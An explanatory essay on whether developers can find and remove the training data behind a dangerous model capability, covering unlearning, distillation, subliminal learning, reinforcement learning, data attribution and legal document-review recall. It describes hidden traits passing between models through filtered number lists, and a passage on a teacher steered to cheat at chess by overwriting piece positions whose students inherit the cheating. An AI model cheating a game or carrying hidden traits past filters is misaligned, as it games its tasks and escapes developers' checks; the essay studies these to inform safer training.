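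Researchers have begun to test unlearning in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to forget the faces of three celebrities and still recognise seven others, with 500 photographs of each person. They then tried to recover the names by adding related information to the prompt and by fine-tuning, either on photographs of the forgotten people or on a related dataset. Many of the methods were vulnerable, and the researchers conclude that current methods often hide knowledge without removing it.

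That conclusion is plausible, given what Deeb and Roger found for text, but these tests are less strict than theirs. Fine-tuning on photographs of the people the model was meant to forget, labelled with the original model's answers, can teach it the names again. Extra information in the prompt may also help the model guess. Recognising a face is also very different from following a diagram of laboratory equipment. To learn whether diagrams or videos had taught a model a technique, researchers would have to train it again without them, as Oji and colleagues did with the Persian sentences.

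## What if the capability did not come from human-written documents?

A search could cover every human-written document and still miss the source of a capability. Models also learn from other models' outputs and from their own attempts at tasks, and models may have written some of the text in a corpus.

### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate way to make smaller, cheaper versions of a model. It also accuses three rival laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to copy the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) also treats the extraction of capabilities as a safety issue.

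Suppose a teacher model learned the laboratory procedure from the 100 documents in the earlier example, and a student model then learned it from the teacher's answers. None of the 100 documents is in the student's corpus, so a forget set that lists only those documents requires no change to the student.

A teacher model can also pass on facts without stating them. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small teacher network on random points with random labels from three classes, so it could only memorise them. They then trained student networks on 60 per cent of the points. Students that saw only the labels scored about 30 per cent on the remaining points, no better than guessing. Students that saw the teacher's probabilities for all three classes scored about 50 per cent. Those probabilities reflect everything the teacher has fitted, including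 the points the students never saw.

In another test, the teacher memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic (addition that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113) without learning the general rule. Students given the teacher's probabilities for enough of these sums got the rest of the 3,830 right, but they did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen. The effect depended on flattening the teacher's probabilities, which gives the small ones more weight. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) also found that students gained knowledge of domains absent from their own data, though they often lost it when they switched to another teacher.

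### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs don't refer to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design. Researchers give the teacher a trait, such as by telling it that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that refers to the trait, then fine-tune the student on the rest. They train a control student on numbers from a copy of the teacher that was not given the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does.

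In the original experiments this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. A short calculation shows why a shared start helps. Write θ₀ for the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + Δ for the teacher's parameters once it has the trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's output on an input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of how each output changes with each parameter. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

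Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the argument no longer applies.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect but found it uneven. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of replies, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. When the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, the same model became less likely to name that animal. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Given one number sequence from the teacher and one from the control, a simple classifier would identify them correctly 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so a search of the text would have found almost nothing.

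Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). In one set-up, a student chose wolves 50.4 per cent of the time with the prompt it had seen in training, but 12.9 per cent without it.

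In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred a preference from a teacher model to a student by training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training corpora, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median advantage over matched controls was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting parameters and data order, those figures fell to 19 per cent and 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

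*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker transfer between models: the trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to each model. But some transfer doesn't depend on a shared model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a hidden trait passed to different student models through ordinary preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) that researchers had selected to carry it. The paper's method could recover a prompt describing the trait from the data, which would help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that gradients show promise for identifying the hidden signals, although earlier attempts to filter such data by influence had mixed results.

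### From traits to skills

A short instruction is enough to produce a trait such as a fondness for owls, but skills are harder to transmit. An early hint that skills could pass the same way came from a small image classifier, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has a second set of untrained outputs. The student learns to match only those extra outputs on artificial inputs. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's answers, yet it recognises digits much better than chance.

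One test in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a skill that no pretraining document could have taught a language model. The skill was predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. After a teacher model trained on 50,000 examples, its predictions explained 92 per cent of the variance in the outputs. A student model then trained on 250,000 of the teacher's continuations of word lists and 10,000 of its answers to ordinary instructions, after a filter had removed digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variance, compared with 27 per cent for the best linear formula. Before training, the model replied in the right format only 0.1 per cent of the time.

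This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the text explained none of the variance, but it did learn the format. Text alone was enough for letter counting, which the model could already do a little. Training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for the control. Fine-tuning only certain layers of both models raised the student's accuracy to 59.8 per cent. A student from a different model family did not improve.

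So subliminal learning can transmit skills, at least between copies of one model. The students still performed well below their teachers, and Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer is possible but don't estimate how often it happens in practice. Nobody appears to have tried it with a long procedure or with hazardous knowledge. But a developer who distils a model into a copy of its own base model can't assume that filtering the teacher's text for dangerous subjects will keep every dangerous skill from reaching the student.

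### Distillation as a way to forget

Distillation can also fail to pass on a skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard unlearning methods to suppress the Korean. As is usual with these methods, a little fine-tuning on Korean restored it. They then trained a new model with random starting parameters to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learned the English, but when fine-tuned on Korean it picked up the language much more slowly than the unlearned model had, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on Korean.

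Another of their experiments separates a model's behaviour from what remains in its parameters. They trained two students to imitate a model that knew only English. One began as the bilingual model and the other with random parameters. Both matched the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly, so testing outputs alone would not have revealed any difference between them, but the formerly bilingual student relearned Korean far faster.

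Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They shrink its parameters θ and add random noise N,

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest setting, this matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter model. But general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, perhaps because the researchers could afford to distil on only a tiny amount of text.

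These results are compatible with Dubiński and colleagues'. Their teachers had the skill and used it, and each student that learned it started from the same base model as its teacher. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the teacher no longer displayed the skill, and forgetting was most durable in students that retained little or nothing of the teacher's parameters. A developer who wants distillation to remove a skill should therefore unlearn the skill first and start the student from fresh parameters. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between unrelated models, which suggests that fresh parameters lower the risk without eliminating it.

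### Text that a model wrote

Developers also use models to rewrite documents or write new ones for the training corpus. If a model turns one laboratory paper into a lecture, an exam and 18 question-and-answer pairs, deleting the paper leaves 20 texts derived from it in the corpus.

To find the descendants, a developer needs the text's lineage. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes provenance (where data came from) from lineage (how people or software transformed it afterwards). For each generated document, the lineage would have to include the source documents, the prompt, the version of the model that wrote it, and any later editing or filtering. With these links, software could start from the laboratory paper and list all 20 descendants, then anything that another model wrote from them.

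Links to source documents aren't enough when the writing model adds information those documents lack. If a paper omits a temperature and the model supplies it from memory, the lineage leads to that paper, but the real source is somewhere in the model's training data. The synthetic textbooks described earlier are a more extreme case, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from only the name of a subject. The lineage therefore has to include the writing model's own corpus, along with the lineage of any synthetic text in that corpus. If another company owns the model, investigators usually can't trace the lineage any further.

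Testing the model that wrote the documents doesn't replace knowing what it was trained on. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on synthetic documents to give them a preference for bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased but passed on much less of it.

*Tracing the Roots* (2026) tries to reconstruct missing dataset lineage. It uses AI agents to read the documentation of datasets used in later stages of training and work out which datasets derive from which. This revealed duplicated material, and test questions that had passed from one dataset to the next. But the method can't identify the individual documents needed for a forget set, because it only traces whole datasets.

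Even a complete record of lineage wouldn't show which documents contributed to the capability. A summary that leaves out the one dangerous step in its source is still a descendant of that source. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which concerns synthetic speech, separates how an item came to exist from how it affected a model. It treats a record of the item's origin as a prerequisite for attribution, because without one it is unclear what an influence score refers to.

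### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics or programming, the grader can be software that checks the answer or runs the code. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each task and compares their scores. Attempt i, with score rᵢ, gets the weight

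Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

and training raises the probability of attempts with positive weights and lowers that of the others. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

In reinforcement learning, the training data includes the model's own attempts at tasks, which didn't exist before training began. The model can also learn facts from the tasks, the grader, and the search results and error messages that any tools return.

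A model can learn a procedure from a grader even if no document in the corpus contains that procedure. In the earlier example, the procedure has 20 steps with ten options each. If the grader reports only whether the whole procedure works, blind guessing is hopeless. If it marks each step separately, ten attempts are enough to find the right option for every step, because the first attempt can use option one throughout, the second option two, and so on.

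### New abilities or old ones?

Reinforcement learning can create an ability without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does the same for language models, which are already trained on a large part of the internet.

The sceptical case relies on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on several mathematics tests. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models consistently overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

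A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent, while the trained model solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's expected score is 45 per cent and the original's is 16 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the original almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first. On this view, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but removed some rarer solutions. A later version of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites 2026 work by Morris and colleagues as evidence that such training mostly activates or rearranges latent abilities and adds less new knowledge.

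*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The paper therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every value of k. The objection is a good one for problems with short answers, but the new measure depends on how well a person or another model can judge the reasoning.

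For a hazardous skill, the distinction between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one may matter less than it seems. A model that gets each of a procedure's ten steps right 30 per cent of the time, independently, completes the procedure about six times in a million. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Before training, the model had no useful ability to complete the procedure, even if the sceptics could say that training only brought out an existing ability.

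Where to look for the sources depends on whether reinforcement learning brings out what a model learned from documents or creates the skill itself. Removing the documents beforehand should prevent a skill that was learned from them, but a skill created by reinforcement learning could return even if every relevant document were removed. Researchers could test this directly by applying the same reinforcement learning to two models, one pretrained with the relevant documents and one without. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models would suit this test, but no published study appears to have run it.

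### Tracing behaviour to attempts

Influence methods assume a fixed list of training examples, and reinforcement learning doesn't have one. Removing an early attempt changes the model slightly, which changes its later attempts, so the retrained model learns from different text. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) proposes a local form of attribution that studies the model at one point in training instead of tracing the whole run. Local scores could help a developer notice a bad habit forming. They are less useful for choosing a forget set, because a new run would produce new attempts. Tasks and graders stay the same between runs, so they are better units to score and remove.

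Some behaviour passes through more than one of these routes. Dubiński and colleagues used a game in which a model can beat a strong chess program only by cheating, for example by overwriting the pieces' positions. They searched for a change to the teacher model's internal activity that maximised a score for winning and cheating. With that change, the teacher won 90.6 per cent of its games. Student models trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for control students. Scoring the number lists for influence might identify the teacher as the source, but it couldn't reveal the game and the grader that shaped the teacher.

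### What the forget set would contain

For a distilled model, the forget set would contain the teacher's outputs that convey the skill, including any probabilities the student trained on. If the skill passed through unrelated text, no small group of outputs is likely to be responsible, so the forget set would have to include every output from that teacher that the student trained on. To replace those outputs, the developer would need a teacher without the skill, which requires a second forget set for the teacher's training data.

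For synthetic text, the list would include the source documents and all text derived from them that still contains the relevant knowledge. It would also include text where that knowledge came from the generating model's own training, even if the source document was harmless.

For reinforcement learning, the list would contain tasks, graders and tool environments. The deletion guarantee can cover this case if D includes the tasks and everything needed to run and grade them, and the model's attempts count as part of the randomness in the training algorithm A, like the random starting parameters. A(D∖F) would then be the distribution of models produced by repeating the training without the listed tasks. The developer would also have to discard the old attempts, because training the next model on their text would be another form of distillation.

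## Is there one complete set of responsible documents to find?

Even if a developer had a record of every document, synthetic text and training task, and could retrain the model as often as it liked, it might not find one true list of responsible documents. The developer could test any forget set directly by retraining without it, but might find many different sets whose removal eliminates the capability, and no reason to choose one over the others.

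Let v(S) be the capability of a model trained on the documents in S, as some test measures it, averaged over the random choices in training. With D as the whole corpus, a removal set is any set R for which

v(D∖R) ≤ τ

where τ is the score at or below which the developer treats the capability as absent. If τ is no lower than the score of an untrained model, the whole corpus is a removal set, so at least one always exists. A removal set is minimal if no smaller set inside it would also do the job.

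Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, use a function like v to decide how to pay people for their data. They point out that a document's value depends on the training algorithm, the test and the rest of the data. A document's responsibility for a skill depends on the same three things.

### Three small corpora

In these examples the skill is either present (v = 1) or absent (v = 0).

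The first corpus has three documents, a, b and c, and any one of them is enough to teach the skill. A document's leave-one-out influence is the drop in v when the developer removes that document alone. This is zero for all three, because the other two still teach the skill. A developer who deleted only documents with measurable leave-one-out influence would therefore delete nothing, even though the only removal set is all three together.

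In the second corpus, a and b each describe a dangerous technique, and c is an ordinary chemistry textbook that explains the terms they use. The skill requires c and at least one of the others, so the minimal removal sets are {c} and {a, b}. The textbook has a leave-one-out influence of 1, while a and b each have 0, so even a perfectly accurate ranking by leave-one-out influence would put the harmless document first.

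The third corpus has ten documents, and any three are enough to teach the skill. Deleting seven leaves three, so the model still learns it. Deleting eight removes the skill completely. There are 45 ways to choose eight documents from ten, and each is a minimal removal set. Two developers could produce lists with only six documents in common and both succeed. With 100 laboratory documents, any ten of which are enough, there are about 1.9 trillion minimal removal sets.

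### What "every responsible document" could mean

One possible meaning is the smallest removal set. Another is the union of all the minimal removal sets, which includes every document that belongs to at least one of them. A third uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Imagine adding the documents to the training set one at a time, in random order, and retraining after each. A document's Shapley value is the average amount by which v rises when its turn comes. For n documents,

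φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum covers every set S that excludes document i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Ghorbani and Zou derive this formula, up to a constant, from three conditions. A document that never changes v gets zero, two documents that always add the same amount get equal values, and values for separate tests add up when the test scores do.

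In the second corpus, the three documents have six possible orders. The textbook completes the skill in four of them, and a and b complete it in one each, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

| Meaning | Any of a, b or c | (a or b) and c | Any 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out influence above zero | None | c | None |
| Smallest removal set | All three | c | Any eight |
| Union of minimal removal sets | All three | All three | All ten |
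| Positive Shapley value | All three | All three | All ten |
| About the dangerous subject | All three | a and b | All ten |

In all three corpora, the union contains exactly the documents with positive Shapley values. This is always true when a skill is all or nothing and deleting data never restores it, but it may not be when capability comes in degrees. Suppose document a adds 60 points to a test score, document b adds 10, and τ is 20. The only minimal removal set is {a}, but b has a Shapley value of 10. In a real corpus, almost any page of clear scientific English might raise the score slightly, so a list of every document with a positive Shapley value could include most of the corpus.

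Selecting only documents with large Shapley values can also miss documents that have many copies. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that identical copies share the credit equally, and objects that someone could claim half the value of a dataset by duplicating it. If 100 copies of a manual share a total value of 1, each gets 0.01, so a cut-off of 0.05 would leave every copy in the corpus.

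Computing exact Shapley values also requires v for every subset of the documents. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders and stopping each one when adding more data barely improves the score. This method is practical for a small model trained on 1,000 patients' records but not for a language model's corpus.

Relevance to the subject is the only definition of "responsible" in the table that a person can apply by reading the documents. It omits the textbook, and it would include a newspaper article that names the technique but teaches nothing. But omitting the textbook is an advantage for a developer who wants to keep a model useful for chemistry.

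### When deleting more restores the skill

Removing more training data can restore a capability that a smaller removal eliminated. Suppose document a explains a procedure, document m gives a wrong temperature, and document b corrects the error. A model trained on all three has the skill. Deleting b leaves the error uncorrected and removes the skill, so {b} is a removal set. Deleting both b and m leaves only the accurate explanation, so the skill returns and the larger set {b, m} is not a removal set.

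Misleading data of this kind exists. In Ghorbani and Zou's experiments on predicting disease, removing the patients with the lowest Shapley values improved the predictions. When they valued the data from 22 British health centres, the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspect this was because the patients there were unusual, in that age didn't distinguish the sick from the healthy.

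A developer therefore can't assume that adding documents to a working forget set is safe. The developer has to test the final list, because a successful test of a shorter version may not apply to it.

### Adding up influences

The influence function described earlier can't represent any of these interactions. It estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members, so if each document has an estimated influence of zero, the group's total is also zero. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation and isn't a property of retraining.

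They add a second term. Let f be the loss on a test, let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ*) describe how the parameters shift when example i loses weight, and let u_S be the sum of these shifts over a group S. For N training examples, removing the group changes f by approximately

(1/N) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

where H_f is the table of second derivatives of f. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second adds up a quantity uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ for every pair of examples in the group, and this is positive when two examples push the model in directions that affect the test similarly.

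The second term matters most when a model has learned something well, because the loss is then near its minimum, and ∇f and every individual influence are close to zero. Suppose the model has one parameter, H_f is 1, and removing any one of ten documents shifts the parameter by 0.1. The formula gives a loss increase of 0.005 for removing one document and 0.5 for removing all ten, which is 100 times as much.

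Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and model by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was higher than that of the additive estimate in every case, by up to 0.67. The models were small, and the largest was a nine-layer image network. They also used the formula to choose 5 per cent of a pool of instruction data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting models averaged 66.9 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random data and 57.3 for data chosen by adding up influences. Redundancy therefore matters for language models too, although choosing data to add is a different task from finding data to remove.

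A correction for pairs still fails on the first small corpus, because removing any one or two documents changes nothing. Even an estimator that got every single document and every pair exactly right would wrongly predict no effect from removing all three. With the 100 laboratory documents, the interaction appears only when 91 are removed.

### Searching for the best set

Even a simple statistical model can defeat a search that builds a list one document at a time. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, study the slope β of a line fitted to data points. After adjusting for other variables, removing a set S of points lowers the slope by exactly

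Σ_{i∈S} xᵢrᵢ / Σ_{i∉S} xᵢ²

where rᵢ is the vertical distance of point i from the original line. The top of the fraction adds up over the removed points, but the bottom shrinks as more points go, so each removal magnifies the effect of the others. (A shrinking denominator is also why removing ten numbers from the earlier list of 100 lowered the average by 11 instead of the predicted 9.9.)

In one of their examples, with five points, the most influential single point doesn't belong to the most influential set of three. The same can happen with documents. Suppose document a accounts for 30 points of a test score, and the other 70 points require b or c, either of which is enough. The best single document to remove is a, but the best pair is {b, c}. A search that removes a first and never puts it back can't find that pair.

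*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) analyses a search that refits the model and recalculates every score after each removal. This solves some cases in which two points cancel each other out. But in the first small corpus every document scores zero, so the search has no basis for choosing which one to remove first.

Checking every combination is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that comparing all sets of ten from 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Their algorithm finds the best set quickly, but it relies on the fraction above, and neural networks have no equivalent formula.

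Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes the model get a single prediction wrong. They used their regression coefficients to propose sets of between 10 and 1,280 examples, then trained 20 models without each set. If removing a set makes the prediction wrong, the smallest such set can be no larger, but a smaller set that nobody tried might also work. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for similar sets so that people can contest a model's decision about them.

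Researchers can also define the groups first and score each as a whole. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators by unlearning one class of picture or one artistic style at a time. On a collection of small photographs, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each class. However, the method can only compare groups that someone has already proposed, and unlearning is an unreliable substitute for retraining in language models.

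### Chance and training order

Because v is an average over training runs, it can hide differences that matter to a developer who will release only one model. Suppose that every model retrained without R₁ completes a procedure in 10 per cent of attempts. Of the models retrained without R₂, one in ten always completes it and the others never do. In both cases, v = 0.1. If the developer instead required that at most one model in 100 succeed more than 20 per cent of the time, only R₁ would qualify.

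*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of results from training with it and the distribution from training without it. The difference can be measured by comparing means or variances, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting task, the example with the largest Wasserstein influence was not the one with the largest effect on the mean. Removing it changed the average prediction only modestly but made results vary much more between runs.

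Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out tests are noisy rather than meaningless. One document may have a real effect that is tiny compared with the variation between runs. Suppose scores vary by 2 percentage points from run to run and removing a document lowers the average by 0.1 points. Bringing the standard error down to half the effect would take about 3,200 runs with the document and 3,200 without it. So a measured influence of zero may mean that other documents compensate for the missing one, or only that the experiment was too small. Chance also affects rankings. In the arithmetic experiments, different random seeds produced almost unrelated lists of influential blocks.

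The order of training also matters. In the second small corpus, a model might learn little from a and b if it trains on them before the textbook. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network on the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made it worse at "sparrow" later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The researchers also found that removing examples for a short period did the most damage when the examples' estimated influence was at its peak. An influence score from the end of training can therefore miss a document that mattered earlier.

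Order also affects what happens after the developer has chosen a forget set. Yu and colleagues, whose experiments with four training orders appeared earlier, prove an impossibility result for linear models with more parameters than training examples. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. The developer applies the same unlearning method to both, raising the loss on the forget set step by step. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between their parameters, then after t steps the difference is

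Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where M depends only on the forget set and the step size. In directions that the forget set covers, the difference grows exponentially. At 10 per cent per step, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models can't both stay close to one retrained model, so at least one of them misses the target.

The theorem covers methods that use only the forget set's gradients, not methods that also use the retain set or certified procedures with more access to the data or the training process. It also doesn't rule out the existence of a removal set. A developer can fix the training order and define v for that order, but a set that works for one order may fail for another.

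### Skipping documents with little influence

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, rank the training data by estimated influence, drop the lowest-ranked examples from both the forget set and the retain set, and run an ordinary unlearning method on the rest. This cut running time by up to about half, and membership inference attacks were about as effective as after unlearning the full forget set.

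This is reasonable for privacy, because unlearning someone's photograph may protect that person very little if the model behaves the same with or without it. The reduction in unlearning work is limited, though, because the best influence method could remove only about 5,000 of 50,000 training images before a retrained model became noticeably worse at classifying the removed ones.

Kleiman and colleagues treat an example as safe to skip if a model retrained without it still gives the right answer. In an appendix, they find that the model is more likely to do so when similar examples remain in the training data. A low-influence example may therefore be one of many good sources for the same knowledge, which is a reason to remove it if that knowledge is dangerous. In the first small corpus, their procedure could drop all three documents from the forget set and leave the skill intact.

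A test closer to removing a capability gives the proposal some support. When the researchers unlearned a whole class of images, accuracy on that class fell to zero even though they skipped the images ranked in the lowest 60 per cent for influence. But the method may have suppressed the whole class, whereas a model retrained with the skipped images would probably still recognise it. The proposal may save time with methods that generalise from a sample, but it would undermine a guarantee that covers only the documents on the list.

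### Any adequate set

A regulator may not need a unique answer. If the aim is to stop a model from helping with a weapon, any removal set will do, even if 44 others would have worked as well. The developer could choose the one that best preserves the model's useful abilities. If w(S) measures the useful abilities of a model trained on S, this is the removal set R with the highest w(D∖R). In the second small corpus, the developer would probably delete the two documents about the technique and keep the textbook, even though deleting only the textbook would remove fewer documents.

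This is a strong reply, and it can work in practice. With their filter, O'Brien and colleagues found a set that was adequate for one of their tests, without knowing which of the deleted documents mattered.

Anyone who settles for an adequate set can't claim to have found every responsible document. Someone who wants to know which supplier's data taught the model a skill needs a rule for dividing responsibility, and different rules give different answers. A set is also adequate only for a particular threshold, test and training recipe. If a larger model could learn the skill from any two of the ten documents in the third corpus, all 45 removal sets would stop working.

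## How could a searcher estimate what was missed?

A developer who can't retrain a model for every candidate forget set needs another way to judge whether a search was thorough. Lawyers have had a similar problem for decades. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the two sides exchange evidence, each side must search its documents, sometimes millions of them, and hand over the relevant ones. It may then have to convince a judge that the search was adequate.

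Searchers can badly overestimate how much they have found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit, where almost 40,000 documents were held in a searchable database. The lawyers wrote requests for information, and paralegals turned these into keyword searches. Each search continued until the lawyer believed it had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents. For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, the searches had found an average of 20 per cent.

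The lawyers had no reason to suspect this, because 79 per cent of the documents they received were relevant and they never saw the rest. Many of the missing documents used unexpected words. People who might have been to blame for an accident called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A system called "trap correction" also appeared in documents as the "wire warp", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours following these names and were still finding new ones when they ran out of time.

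For most requests, less than 2 per cent of the database was relevant, so a random sample of the whole would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled the parts they expected to contain many missed documents. Other parts could have contained more missed documents, so their estimate that the searches found 20 per cent of the relevant documents is an upper limit. This kind of sample can therefore prove only that a search was bad.

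### Technology-assisted review

In technology-assisted review, reviewers first label a group of documents, often called the seed set, as relevant or irrelevant. Software trains a classifier on these labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers then label the top-ranked documents, the software retrains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers decide to stop. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) describe the main versions of this method in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*.

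In an older version, training ends once the classifier is accurate enough, and the classifier then sorts the rest of the collection. To measure the classifier's accuracy, an expert labels a random control set, which the software never trains on. If the control set contains 200 relevant documents and the classifier finds 170, its estimated recall is 85 per cent. Some newer systems use a language model as the classifier, and people revise its prompt until its decisions match the expert's. After many revisions, the prompt may fit the control set too closely, so the final test needs documents that weren't used to revise it.

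A developer could build a forget set this way, but relevant documents would be so rare that an ordinary control set would be useless. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale* (2015), the American judge Andrew Peck approved an agreement that called for samples with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents. If one document in 2,000 were relevant, a control set of that size would contain about one relevant document.

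### Sampling the discarded documents

A common final check is the elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a court ordered such a test after a keyword search.

A low elusion rate doesn't imply high recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a review finds 55,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others, of which 5 per cent, or 45,000, are relevant. Recall is therefore only 55 per cent.

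A patent dispute shows how easily people can mistake a low elusion rate for a small number of missed documents. One company sampled 2,397 of its 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 per cent. Its opponent then proposed another keyword query, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. In the *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro (2023), a court-appointed official, took this as a reason to doubt the test. But the test had worked. Two hits in 2,397 suggest that the company had discarded about 490 relevant documents, and a random sample of 2,397 has an 89 per cent chance of missing any particular 28.

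Courts don't expect perfect recall. American rules require a reasonable search, proportionate to the needs of the case. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the right recall target depends on what is at stake and what further searching would cost, and they reject the common belief that a review is complete at some fixed recall, such as 75 or 80 per cent. Peck also wrote that courts shouldn't hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review.

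### One hundred million discarded documents

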